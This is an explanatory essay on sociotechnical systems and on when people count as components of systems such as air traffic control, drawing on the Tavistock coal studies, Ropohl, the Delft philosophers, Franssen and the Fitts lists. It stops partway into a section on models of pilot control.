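# People as Parts of Automated Infrastructure: The Sociotechnical View and Accountability

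## Background: systems made of people and machines

A sociotechnical system is one that performs its function only through people, machines and rules working together. Hospitals, railways and power grids are examples. So is air traffic control, where handling even a single aircraft involves people, machines and rules.

Suppose the crew of an airliner flying at 33,000 feet wants to climb to 37,000, where the aircraft will burn less fuel. The pilot radios the air traffic controller, who keeps aircraft apart in that block of airspace. The controller checks a display on which software plots nearby traffic from radar returns and transponder signals. Seeing no conflict, the controller says the aircraft's call sign and the new altitude. The pilot repeats both, because the rules require it and so that the controller can catch a mishearing. The pilot then sets the new altitude in the autopilot, and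 the aircraft climbs.

Any of these steps can go wrong. A transponder can transmit a false altitude, and then even a careful controller will approve the climb based on wrong information. Two pilots can transmit at the same moment and block each other. A controller with fifteen aircraft on the frequency can overlook the one that matters to the climb. Other parts of the system catch some faults; the repetition, for example, catches many misheard numbers. The safety of the climb therefore depends on how the parts interact as well as on how well each one works.

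Engineers define a system as a set of interacting parts with a boundary around it, and whatever lies outside the boundary is its environment. A system's function is the job it does for those who rely on it. The function of air traffic control, for example, is to keep aircraft apart while traffic keeps moving. A subsystem is a part that can be described as a system in its own right, with its own inputs, outputs and function. The radio link is one, since it takes in speech at one end and delivers it at the other. A role is the set of tasks, rules and powers that a design assigns to whoever fills a position. An operator is a person who performs a function inside the system, as the controller and the pilot do, while the passengers are users. A human component is a person described by the function he or she performs in the larger system. Defining exactly what qualifies a person as a part is harder,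 and there are several competing formal criteria.

### The coal studies

The word "sociotechnical" comes from coal mining. After the Second World War, Britain nationalised its mines and continued to mechanise them. Eric Trist, a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, recalled in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity did not keep pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 percent. Mumford (2006), in *The story of socio-technical design*, traces the institute to a group of therapists, researchers and consultants who had helped war-damaged soldiers return to civilian life and thought their methods would also be useful in industry. Trist's co-author, Ken Bamforth, had been a miner.

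Their 1951 paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, compared two ways of mining coal. Under the older "hand-got" method, a small group worked its own stretch of coal and did the whole job. Nobody from outside could supervise the group continuously underground, so it supervised itself, which Trist and Bamforth called "responsible autonomy". The longwall method introduced large cutting machinery and a single long face. Managers split the job by task and by shift, gave each man one task, and had supervisors do the coordination that the small groups had done themselves. Trist and Bamforth concluded that the new arrangement had broken up the working groups, and that low output and absence resulted from the interaction between the machinery and the social organisation. They wrote that one could understand the miners' troubles "only in terms of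 the detailed engineering facts".

The evidence was thin by later standards. In *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2008) describe it as ethnographic, consisting of long interviews with twenty miners and conversations with people in management and training. Such interviews can show how the men experienced a change, but not that organising the work differently would have produced more coal with the same machines.

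Trist believed he had already seen a case where it did. In 1949 Bamforth had gone back to the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work and found a new seam, the Haighmoor, in which groups of miners swapped roles and shifts and ran the work with very little supervision. They had revived the old group practices at a higher level of mechanisation. Accidents were rare and productivity was high. But the regional coal board feared that other miners would expect the same, and it stopped the research and objected to any mention of the seam in the 1951 paper. The founding study of the field therefore documents the failure and says little about the success that had prompted it. (This is Trist's own account, given three decades later.)

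A better test came in the Durham coalfield, where Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On both faces, three shifts completed a cycle of work each day. The first undercut the coal with electrical machines, the second shovelled it onto a conveyor and propped the roof, and the third moved the conveyor forward and enlarged the tunnels. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid only for its own task. On the "composite" face, 41 men shared one pay note equally and rotated among tasks and shifts by a scheme of their own.

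| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule at the end of the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks run without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Men on the conventional face spent 32 percent of their time on work outside the cycle, and 25 of those 32 percentage points went to work that one group had made for another. Cuttermen, whose pay depended on the yards they cut, left coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers set roof props without much thought for the men who would have to move the conveyor past them. Since the extra work carried extra pay, nobody had a reason to complain about it. The face as a whole ran late, even though each group did reasonably well by its own measure.

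Trist and colleagues warned that comparing a single pair of faces established the direction of the difference but not its size. They expected the best conventional faces to outperform the worst composite ones. The two faces also had different pay schemes, so the table can't separate the effect of pay from that of work organisation. A second comparison looked at two composite faces at the same pit, under the same pay agreement. The men on one face mostly kept to a single task and place, while those on the other moved about freely. The freer team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal. When conditions worsened and the load grew, one-day absences doubled on the more rigid face and hardly changed on the other. With pay held constant, the organisation of the work still made a difference, though its effect on output was much smaller than the difference in the first comparison.

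Machinery did not always break up groups either. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, argue that miners' groups kept their autonomy through successive new technologies and payment systems, and lost it only when full automation arrived together with surveillance that made the work visible. On that reading, a new machine matters a good deal because of what it lets managers see and direct.

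### Joint optimisation

The Tavistock researchers drew from the mines the principle of joint optimisation, which means designing the work and the machinery together and judging them by how well they fit each other. The usual practice, which Trist called following the technological imperative, was to choose the equipment first, build whatever organisation it seemed to need, and then make up for the harm to workers with better pay or friendlier supervision.

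Suppose results depend on the work design and the machines together. If engineers choose the machines that score best on a purely technical measure, and somebody then finds the best work design for those machines, they may still miss the best combination. *Socio-Technical Theory* (Abbas and Michael, 2023) quotes the Tavistock version of this claim, in which the best whole "tends to require a less than optimum state for each separate dimension". "Tends to" is appropriate because if the same work design were best whatever the machines, the two could be chosen separately without loss. The Durham figures are evidence that in coal mining, results depended on how well the work design fit the machines.

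The researchers also took from biology the idea of an open system, one that keeps itself steady while exchanging things with its environment. Fred Emery, Trist's long-standing collaborator, wanted to reserve "sociotechnical" for organisations that depend directly on equipment and materials for what they produce, and to exclude those whose main business is values, norms or the distribution of power. Later writers have mostly dropped this restriction, but air traffic control would clearly qualify even under it.

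### Two uses of one word

The founders of the sociotechnical approach wanted to improve work. Mumford, who applied the approach to office computing for decades, names its two most important values as democracy at work and humanising work through the redesign of jobs. Employees were to say for themselves what they needed from a new system. The approach openly opposed treating people as replaceable parts. In a table that Abbas and Michael reproduce, Trist contrasts an old paradigm, which treated a man as an extension of the machine and "an expendable spare part", with a new one, in which he complements the machine and is "a resource to be developed". The same thinking led Tavistock to prefer "redundancy of functions", where an organisation protects itself against failure by training each person to do several things, over "redundancy of parts", where it keeps spare people who each do one narrow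 thing.

Many companies tried these methods in the 1970s, but few of the attempts lasted. Lean production and cost cutting displaced them in the harsher economy of the 1980s and 1990s. Mumford thinks firms found bureaucracy safer.

The term "sociotechnical" stayed in use after the programme ended, and in later engineering a "sociotechnical system" is one that has people among its parts. Walker and colleagues distinguish sociotechnical theory, which is about joint optimisation, from a sociotechnical system, which can be any combination of social and technical elements engaged in goal-directed behaviour. Systems-engineering standards commonly list people among a system's elements, next to hardware, software, facilities and procedures. These lists don't cover the quality of people's jobs, so an engineer can correctly name the controller as a component and still design a miserable job for them.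 Baxter, in *Socio-technical Systems*, observes that most systems now fit the label but few developers use sociotechnical methods, and complains that writers don't agree on what the label covers.

The two uses overlap somewhat. Around 1960 the Tavistock group studied chemical plants and power stations, where workers no longer handled the product. In Trist's summary, the worker stood "outside the technology, adjusting, interpreting, monitoring", and his essential task was to keep a complex process steady, usually with others. This shows that a person can be part of a system while working outside its machinery. Air traffic controllers do similar work.

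"Sociotechnical" is the standard word. "Socio-mechanical system" occasionally appears for the same idea, with the emphasis on machinery, but it has no settled definition or established literature of its own.

### How airspace is laid out

Air traffic authorities divide controlled airspace into sectors, blocks with fixed edges, a floor and a ceiling. One controller, or a small team in a busy sector, handles all the controlled aircraft inside. The central duty is separation, keeping every pair of aircraft at least a set distance apart. For cruising airliners tracked by radar, a common standard is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either is enough. When an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, the controller hands it over to the next sector's controller, who uses a different radio frequency. Each sector is thus a subsystem that aircraft enter and then leave, still separated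 and on terms the next controller has agreed to.

Traffic managers balance demand against capacity across the whole airspace rather than separating individual aircraft. If a line of thunderstorms closes several routes, a traffic manager may hold departures on the ground at distant airports so that controllers downstream don't receive more aircraft than they can handle.

Pilots fly the aircraft and normally follow air traffic controllers' instructions, but the captain has the final say over the flight's safety and may deviate from an instruction in an emergency.

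Two automatic warning systems back these people up. Conflict alert is software on the ground that projects each aircraft's path a short way ahead and flags a pair on the controller's display when they look likely to come too close. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, is an onboard device that exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, sounds and displays an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS doesn't rely on the controller or ground radar, and in many control centres the controller learns of its instruction only when a pilot reports it over the radio.

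### Control, responsibility, accountability, liability

People often use the words control, responsibility, accountability and liability interchangeably. Control is the power to make something happen one way rather than another. A person has moral responsibility for an outcome when others can fairly praise or blame them for it, or ask them to make amends. The usual reference for accountability is Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who defined it in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault.

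An invented case shows how they differ. A technician at a control centre skips a test after a software update, and the display now shows one aircraft 2,000 feet higher than it is. A controller, seeing plenty of room, clears a second aircraft to climb. TCAS sounds an alert in both cockpits and the pilots follow its instructions. The aircraft miss each other, but the sudden manoeuvre breaks a passenger's wrist.

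The controller had control over the clearance, which she chose to give and could have withheld, but she had no control over the display and no reason to doubt it. It would therefore be unfair to blame her, and the technician is a much better candidate for responsibility. She is still accountable, because the authority that licenses her can call her in, question her about the clearance and suspend her licence, and she must explain herself even if the explanation clears her completely. The airline must pay for the passenger's wrist injury. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must compensate a passenger injured in an accident on board an international flight, and up to a set sum it must pay even if it proves that it was not at fault. It may then try to recover the money from the air traffic control provider.

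## When a person counts as part of a system

It is hard to explain why an air traffic controller counts as part of the air traffic control system but a passenger doesn't, since the system would be pointless without passengers. Philosophers of technology have proposed several rules for deciding who counts as part of a system, and these rules sometimes conflict.

### Ropohl's four sets

Günter Ropohl, a philosopher of technology in Frankfurt, wanted one vocabulary for people and machines, because he thought engineers ignored the social side of their work and social scientists knew too little about technology. Ropohl, in *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*, defines a system as a collection of four sets:

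S = {A, F, K, P}

A is the set of the system's attributes, meaning its inputs, outputs and internal states. F is the set of functions that link them, so that a given input in a given state leads to a given output. ("Function" here just means what the system does, whether or not anybody wants it done.) K is the set of parts, and P is the set of relations between the parts. A and F describe the system from outside, as a box that turns inputs into outputs, while K and P describe the inside of the box. For one sector of airspace the four sets might look like this:

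| Symbol | Meaning | In one sector |
|---|---|---|
| A | Attributes | Pilots' requests and radar returns; the number of aircraft present; clearances |
| F | Functions | Which clearance follows from which request, given the traffic |
| K | Parts | Controller, display, radio, written procedures |
| P | Relations between parts | The display informs the controller; the procedures limit what she may approve |

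Any part in K may itself be a system with four sets of its own, and the sector is in turn a part of the national airspace. Of the general laws Ropohl adds, the most relevant here is equifunctionality, which means that different structures can produce the same function. Controllers with radar keep aircraft apart. Controllers over the oceans did the same with different parts and relations. They had no radar, so they worked from positions that crews reported by radio and left much larger gaps between aircraft.

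This law lets Ropohl put people and machines in the same roles. He starts from the "action system", anything that turns one situation into another according to goals, such as a person, a firm or a whole society. Each has a subsystem that does physical work, another that handles information, and another that sets goals. Machines can do much of the physical work and information handling that people do. A sociotechnical system is an action system that divides these jobs between people and machines. On this account, a controller is part of the system in the same sense as her display, because each performs some of its functions.

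Ropohl writes that people and technical devices can each perform a great many functions, "except for the goal-setting function of course". He gives no argument for this exception, and it needs one, because machines already set intermediate targets. An autopilot selects a pitch angle to reach an altitude, and TCAS selects whether an aircraft should go up or down. Ropohl presumably means the ends that those targets serve, such as getting everyone down without a collision, but philosophers disagree about whether machines could set those too. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes an argument by Christian List that an AI system could be a genuine intentional agent, if that is the best way to interpret its behaviour. If List is right, a machine could in principle have ends of its own, but that would not settle whether anyone should let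 it choose the ends of an airspace. Ropohl's exception is therefore easier to defend as a claim about who has the authority to set goals than about who has the ability.

The exception also gives an individual worker limited protection, because an organisation can set goals for everyone in it. Humans still choose the goals, but a particular worker may have no part in choosing them. A controller whose employer fixes the separation standard, the staffing and the traffic load may work a whole shift without doing anything Ropohl would call goal-setting.

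Ropohl's notation doesn't determine what belongs in K. He regards systems as models. They correspond to real things, but people draw them for a purpose and leave things out. An engineer who omits the controller from K has drawn a different model, and the notation gives no grounds for calling it wrong.

### What the function needs and design can shape

*Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems* (Kroes, Franssen and colleagues, 2006), by four philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposes a rule for what to include in a system. It starts from an inconsistency at MIT, whose Engineering Systems Division had described society both as a defining dimension of engineering systems and as their context. MIT's working answer was that the boundary depends on the purpose at hand. The Delft group distrusted this answer because what suits an engineer's purposes largely reflects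 how the professions happen to have divided up the work, and that division may itself be causing trouble.

Their rule is to include anything that the system needs for its intended function and that people can design. An airliner can't fly without air, but nobody designs the atmosphere, so it belongs to the environment. People do design the in-flight magazine, but the rule excludes it because passengers would reach their destinations without it. Runways, radio procedures and controllers meet both conditions. Less obviously, so do flying schools, licensing bodies, insurers, banks and laws. Aviation as it now runs depends on all of these, and people, mostly lawyers and policy makers, can redesign them.

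Kroes and colleagues argue against counting only the hardware as the system and treating everything else as context, because the hardware alone may not be a system at all. A baggage conveyor, a runway, an airplane and a booking computer have few technical relations with one another, and it is hard to see what would bind them into a whole without the people and rules. This is a good argument that the system must include something social, but it doesn't establish how much.

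They then sort engineering systems by what has to be inside for the system to work:

| | No people performing functions inside | People performing functions inside |
|---|---|---|
| No social institutions | Tyre of the landing gear | Airplane |
| Social institutions | ? | Civil aviation |

The Delft group classifies systems by whether they need people and whether they need institutions. A tyre does its job on landing without anyone operating it. An airplane needs a pilot, who performs one function among several. Civil aviation needs pilots and controllers, and also the institutions that train, license and insure them. Of these three, the group calls only civil aviation sociotechnical. It puts a question mark in place of an example of a system that needs institutions but no people. It is hard to think of one, since on the group's own account people produce institutions and keep them running.

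They also use the table to argue against thinking of systems as Russian dolls, each a larger copy of the one inside it. Moving from the tyre to the airplane to civil aviation brings in new kinds of parts. Metal and rubber parts obey physical laws, but the larger system also includes pilots, who can decide whether to follow rules, and the rules themselves, which have no weight or location.

However, people meet the "open to design" condition only if it is read generously. Kroes and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is questionable whether agents as such are open to design, and rely on the point that training can change their behaviour. Designers can plan a controller's training, her workstation and the phrases she uses on the radio, but they don't design the controller herself. Strictly speaking, then, the rule places only her trained performance of a role inside the system's boundary.

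### Why only the operator is replaceable

The Delft group distinguishes four roles people can have in relation to a system, adding two to those of operator and user. Designers draw up the specifications or set the norms that other designers follow. Some operators also redesign the system while working in it.

A machine can in principle replace an operator because she contributes a subfunction. Engineers can specify what that subfunction must deliver, and anything that delivers it can take her place (equifunctionality). Autopilots, for example, already do much of the flying that pilots once did by hand. A user contributes no subfunction. Engineers could fill an airliner with what Kroes and colleagues call "auto-passengers", but this would be absurd because the aircraft would take off and land without transporting anybody. Similarly, they say that a television left on after the viewer leaves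 the room is operating but not functioning, because nobody is using it. A thing has a technical function only in relation to somebody's purposes, so removing every user would also remove the function.

Saying that a machine could in principle replace the operator means only that some redesign of the system would work without her. This can be true even if nobody knows how to build that redesign, or if it would be worse than the current system.

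The argument is weaker for designers. Kroes and colleagues leave them outside the system because they think replacing designers with hardware makes as little sense as replacing users. But designers deliver something that others can specify, such as a drawing or a program, and software already produces some of both. The argument about auto-passengers covers deciding what the thing is for and how good it has to be, but it doesn't cover drafting, which is less like using.

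Traditional engineering assumes a designer who stands outside the product and finishes it. Kroes and colleagues depart from this mainly by including operators who redesign the system from within. Suppose controllers at two neighbouring centres notice that arriving aircraft keep crossing the boundary too high, and agree on a lower crossing altitude. In doing their job, they have also changed the system. Many people in aviation do this continually, and Kroes and colleagues conclude that the idea of "total design control" is problematic. They don't draw the consequence for automation. A machine that took over the controllers' separation work would meet the specification of their role, but nobody would be in a position to notice that aircraft were crossing too high unless the designers had given that task to someone else.

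### A user, an instrument and an object

Maarten Franssen, one of the four, later tried to write the structure down as a formula. In *Sociotechnische systemen als hybride systemen*, a lecture to Dutch engineers, Franssen (2015) asked how to model a car with a driver in it. A physical model treats the driver as more inputs and outputs, with petrol, oxygen and food going in and exhaust gas and heat coming out. A social model gives a table of payoffs for people who have to coordinate with each other, and it leaves out the car. Franssen also criticised the definition by Mario Bunge, an Argentine-Canadian philosopher. Bunge contradicted himself by classing a "technosystem", which consists of people and artefacts, as a kind of social system while holding that social systems consist only of people.

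Franssen's alternative is what he calls an instrumental system:

IT⟨user, CC⟨instrument, object⟩⟩

Read it from the inside out. CC is a causal relation, in which the instrument acts on the object. IT is a relation that is partly causal and partly intentional: the user works the instrument, and does so for a purpose. Only a being with intentions can fill the user slot, while concrete things fill the other two. Franssen (2014), in *Modelling Systems in Technology as Instrumental Systems*, takes nutcracking as a simple case, with a person, a nutcracker and a nut. For someone driving passengers about, it becomes

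IT⟨driver, CC⟨vehicle, passengers⟩⟩

Now suppose a client hires the driver:

IT⟨client, CC⟨IC⟨driver, vehicle⟩, passengers⟩⟩

The client is now the user, and the driver and vehicle, joined by the relation IC, are the instrument. In this scheme, a human component is a person who is part of an instrument that someone else uses. The instrument is a hybrid because the driver still has intentions, and the client gets it to move by talking to the driver.

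The formula can nest, so that one whole instrumental system becomes the object of another. Franssen works up to a case in which a system owner, through an operator with a device, regulates a trip that a client is making with a hired driver. He counts two devices, four people and four perspectives. Air traffic control fits the same pattern if one simplifies a good deal:

IT⟨air traffic authority, CC⟨IC⟨controller, radio⟩, IT⟨airline, CC⟨IC⟨pilot, aircraft⟩, passengers⟩⟩⟩⟩

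The controller is part of the authority's instrument, and that instrument acts on a flight, which includes a pilot who can understand an instruction and, in an emergency, depart from it. Calling that relation "causal" stretches the word. In a comparable case, Franssen notes that the instrument works cognitively and socially. Still, the notation has one clear advantage over a list of components, because anyone who includes a person in it has to state whose instrument that person is part of.

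Franssen also argues that engineers can design only the roles of a system's operators, as sets of instructions. In a chapter of the Delft Design for Values Institute's *Handbook of Ethics, Values and Technological Design*, he points out that sociotechnical systems grow module by module and that suppliers typically deliver them incomplete, leaving the client or owner to add the operators later. According to the summary of his lecture by KIVI, the Dutch engineering institute, people "never coincide with their roles" and usually hold several at once. A controller may also be a parent, a union member and the holder of a licence she could lose, and unlike a valve, she considers her instructions from all of these positions.

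Designers take advantage of this. They expect an operator to do what the role prescribes, and also to rescue the system when the design falls short. Franssen quotes a 2009 handbook chapter by Mitchell and Roberts, which sums up how designers typically see the operator's role as "ensure everything works!" Only someone who can look at the system partly from outside can do that. The operator must therefore follow procedures and also notice when they have stopped making sense, and no procedure can list all those occasions in advance.

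### Working through the cases

Under the Delft rule, an air traffic controller is part of the system because the present design depends on what she does to keep aircraft apart, and her role and training can be designed. If engineers found another way to keep aircraft apart, she would no longer be part of that system, though she might well have a different role in the new one.

Pilots likewise count as parts of both the airplane and civil aviation. The rules formalize Franssen's rescue duty by giving the captain authority to deviate from an instruction in an emergency. This authority is ordinary for a pilot, although it sounds strange to say that a component has official permission to stop following its system's instructions.

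An aircraft passenger is a user and is therefore outside the system. In Franssen's formula, the passenger can also be the object, the thing that the aircraft moves. Passengers can also become operators for a few minutes. Airlines ask people who sit beside an overwing exit whether they are willing to open it in an evacuation. A passenger who opens the exit performs a function that a crew member or a motor could have performed, and while doing so is as much a part of the system as the crew.

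In a footnote, Kroes and colleagues discuss the driver who is also the user. A woman driving herself to work is part of the transport system as its driver and outside it as its user. A self-driving car could take over the driving, but it would still be her trip to work. Whether someone counts as part of the system therefore depends on the role, and one person can be both inside and outside it at once. Franssen adds that in road traffic each driver is both a user of the system and a part of the system the other drivers use, since their behaviour determines how fast and how safely each of them can travel.

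There is a current dispute about whether the remote staff who help robotaxis are operators, and whether to call them "assistants" or "drivers". *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* reports the industry's position that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety, but argues that people in every such role, including standby staff and maintainers, can be expected to affect safety even if nobody thinks of them as drivers. Under the Delft rule, the job title makes no difference. If the vehicle can't finish its trip without the remote worker's input, and the company designed the procedure for giving it, the worker is part of the system, though it doesn't follow that she is to blame for a crash.

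### Disputes about the boundary

The Delft rule depends on an intended function, and Kroes and colleagues themselves doubt that civil aviation has one. Airlines want profitable flights, passengers want cheap and punctual ones, and people who live under the approach path want fewer night flights. None of these groups can impose its view on the rest. Franssen and Kroes make a related point in *Sociotechnical Systems*, that infrastructure has many scattered and varied users. If nobody can say what the function is, the rule can't determine which parts are necessary. For example, an office that handles noise complaints is necessary if the function is to move people at a noise level the neighbours accept, but optional if the function is only to move people.

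One reply is to apply the rule at a lower level. People disagree about what aviation is for, but hardly anyone disputes that a sector controller's job is to keep aircraft apart, and relative to that function the boundary is fairly clear. The other is to stop treating membership as a plain fact and always say "part of the system for doing such-and-such", as Franssen's formula requires anyway. Both replies work, but they leave no answer to who belongs to civil aviation as such, and they imply that anyone who describes a person as a component has already taken a position on what the system is for.

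Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electric power networks, drew the boundary differently. He counted natural resources as part of the system, along with artefacts, organisations and laws, and left in the environment only what affects the system or is affected by it, but not both. By that standard passengers would seem to belong inside the system, since they and the airlines shape each other's choices. In a line that Kroes and colleagues quote, Hughes called inventors, engineers, managers, financiers and workers "components of but not artefacts in the system". Unlike the system's other elements, they are free to act, and they often close the feedback loop by noticing that performance has drifted from the goal and correcting it.

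Hughes holds that people are components of a system and also that, unlike artefacts, they are free to act. These claims are compatible because "component" refers to what a person contributes, while "artefact" refers to how a thing came to exist and what it exists for. An air traffic controller contributes by keeping aircraft apart, but no one made her for that purpose. Because people are free to act, an engineer would be wrong to expect the human parts of a system to behave like manufactured ones.

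The French sociologist Bruno Latour treated people and things alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him the claims that technology substantially alters human action and that anything that makes a difference to a system is an agent, which makes human and technological agency symmetrical. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek accepts that technology shapes action but rejects the full symmetry. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, rejects it more firmly. According to Lilley's *The "Human-Machine" Schism in STS*, Collins holds that machines can only behave, while humans perform intentional acts, some of which depend on having grown up in a culture.

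Latour's approach is useful for tracing what happened. If a transponder transmits a false altitude and a controller relies on it to approve a climb, an investigator who looks only at the human agents will miss the most important link. But the investigator can ask the controller, unlike the transponder, why she approved the climb, and she can give a reason and defend it or admit that it was a poor one. Kroes and colleagues complain that treating people and devices as similar nodes in a network makes these systems harder to model, because it leaves out the difference between a part that follows causal laws and a part that acts on reasons. They have no finished alternative, and they observe that social scientists model people either as bundles of dispositions or as choosers of the best available option, with no unified approach. Ottens, Franssen and colleagues (2006), in *Modelling infrastructures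 as socio-technical systems*, offered a scheme with technical elements, social elements and actors as separate categories, which they called preliminary.

### From describing people as parts to treating them as parts

"People are parts of the system" can mean that this description is accurate, that engineers should design for people as parts, or that an organisation may treat them as mere parts. The criteria above support the first claim, but people sometimes talk as if it implied the other two.

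Moving from describing a system to saying how it should be designed requires extra premises, but they are easy to supply. Aircraft stay apart only if controllers do their work well, and how well they do it depends partly on designers' choices, such as what the display shows and how much traffic one person handles. People who design a system on which lives depend ought to make choices that allow it to work. This last premise is a moral one, which no description could provide, but few would deny it. Designers should therefore take account of what controllers can and can't do. Kroes and colleagues make a modest version of this point when they remark that there is no use in designing an airplane nobody could fly, and the Durham coal faces are evidence that the choice of work design affects results.

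This argument gives designers a reason to care about boredom or exhaustion only when it leads to errors. If a controller is miserable but her separation record is perfect, the argument gives them no reason to change anything. The Tavistock researchers thought they had a reason even then, but it depended on the additional premise that humane work is valuable for its own sake.

An organisation treats someone as a mere part when it considers only the function she performs. It keeps her while she performs it, replaces her when something cheaper performs it as well, and ignores any complaint that doesn't affect output. Someone might defend this using the Delft account. An operator belongs to the system because she performs a subfunction, and anything else that performs it could take her place. She therefore has no standing in the system beyond her performance, and the organisation may treat her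 accordingly.

The last step is the problem, because the Delft rule includes only a role and its performance in the system. The organisation deals with a whole person, most of whom the rule leaves out. It can reassign the role without wronging anyone, but if it rosters the controller for a tenth night shift in a row, she loses sleep. An accurate account of what she contributes doesn't establish what others owe her.

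Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, described people and machines in the same terms but objected to using people as machinery. Cybernetics analyses both as systems that steer themselves by feedback. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener called it degrading to chain a man to an oar as a source of power, and nearly as degrading to give him a repetitive factory task that needs almost none of his brain. He also argued that when an organisation uses people as cogs, it hardly matters that they are flesh and blood, because whatever serves as an element in a machine is an element in it. In Wiener's account, people become cogs because of how an organisation uses them, and it can use them that way without any theory of systems.

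In *The Myth of the Machine* (1967), the American historian and critic Lewis Mumford argued that the first great machine was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids. Its parts were human beings, specialised and interchangeable, who worked under central direction. He called such an organisation a megamachine. His account of Egypt is simplified, but this extreme example is useful here because the workforce did build the pyramids. Anyone who thinks a system's success justifies how it treats the people in it has to accept that building the pyramids justified the treatment of these workers. The example also shows that people can be used as parts of a machine with very little technology.

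A more practical objection to treating operators as mere parts follows from Franssen's work. Designers count on operators to rescue the system when the design fails, and operators can do that only if they have their own views and the confidence to act on them. An organisation that punishes every departure from procedure will train both out of them, leaving it with obedient operators who can't rescue the system. This argument should appeal even to a manager with no interest in ethics. It would no longer apply if engineers built a system that didn't need rescuing, but the moral objection would still hold for anyone working in it.

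Even when operators are treated well, Franssen sees a difficulty inherent in their role. Designers ask one person to act both as a reliable component and as an independent judge of the whole system. These demands can conflict within seconds, as they did for a crew over Überlingen in 2002 when a controller and the aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS) gave opposite instructions. In the handbook chapter, Franssen argues that such roles conflict with operators' autonomy as persons and cast doubt on whether it is justified to assign them the particular responsibilities that come with the job.

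## How engineers model the human part

Engineers who include a person in a design have to describe that person in terms compatible with their descriptions of equipment, such as a radio or a display. They have done this by comparing people with machines, writing equations for how people steer, estimating how often people make mistakes, and ranking how much of a job a computer takes over. These methods work fairly well for the operator as a reliable component, in Franssen's terms, but less well for the operator as an independent judge.

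### Fitts's lists

In 1950 the board planning the future US air traffic control system paid for ten psychologists to work out what people should do in it. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), which considered four arrangements. Machines could run everything, either alone or with people monitoring them; they could do most of the work and leave certain critical functions to people; or people could stay in charge, with better displays and computers to help them. To guide the choice, the psychologists listed what people did better than the machines of the day and what the machines did better.

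| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
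| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Researchers call deciding which jobs go to people and which to machines "function allocation". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, date the field from the Fitts list, a pair of lists of what people do better and what machines do better.

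Measurements supported some of the entries. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see the instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. The psychologists admitted that other entries were "little better than informed opinions" and warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do.

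They considered more than whether a person or a machine performed each function better. A person who has to take over in an emergency needs to know what the traffic was doing beforehand, and they thought someone who only watches a machine would get bored and lose track. They therefore wanted controllers to have active work, and proposed that machines monitor people rather than the reverse. Equipment could, for example, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

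The report also treated the controller as a channel for information, using a measure from the new theory of communication. A message that picks out one of N equally likely alternatives carries log₂ N bits. A signal that grants or withholds take-off clearance carries one bit, while a choice among twenty alternatives carries about 4.3 bits and needs at least five yes-or-no signals. The amount of information in a message therefore depends on what the listener already expects. Air Force researchers had found that 75 to 90 percent of the content of messages from aircraft to control towers was redundant, which helps explain how an experienced controller can follow radio chatter that a newcomer finds unintelligible. Fitts and colleagues were sure that people work best within certain limits on the rate of information, but could only guess at those limits.

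Comparing people with machines, function by function, is still standard practice. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), engineering psychologists typically work backward from a system's goal and predict whether automation or a person would meet each subgoal more reliably and economically.

### The pilot as an equation

A US Air Force technical report, based on a chapter by Fitts, organises its section on control design around "man as a link in a control system". Other researchers treated people literally as such links. During the Second World War, Arnold Tustin, a British electrical engineer, studied men aiming power-driven guns. He hoped to find a roughly linear relation between the error a man saw and the movement he made, because engineers could then analyse the man with the same mathematics they used for automatic devices.

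Two earlier researchers, Crowley and Skan, had thought it almost impossible to model pilots, because a pilot changes how he flies when he moves to a different aircraft. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, McRuer and Krendel (1974) based a model on that same change.

Suppose a pilot watches a marker on a screen and moves a small stick to keep it on a fixed line, while an irregular signal keeps pushing it away. Any such signal is a mixture of slow and fast waves. For each frequency, a "transfer function" gives the size of the response compared with the signal that caused it, and how late the response comes. The crossover model describes the pilot and the machine together:

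Yp(jω) · Yc(jω) = ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Yp | The pilot's transfer function, from the error she sees to the movement she makes |
| Yc | The machine's transfer function, from her movement to the motion it produces |
| ω | Frequency in radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3) |
| j | The square root of −1, which keeps track of timing |
| ωc | The crossover frequency, at which the combined response is exactly as large as the error |
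| τ | The effective delay, in seconds |

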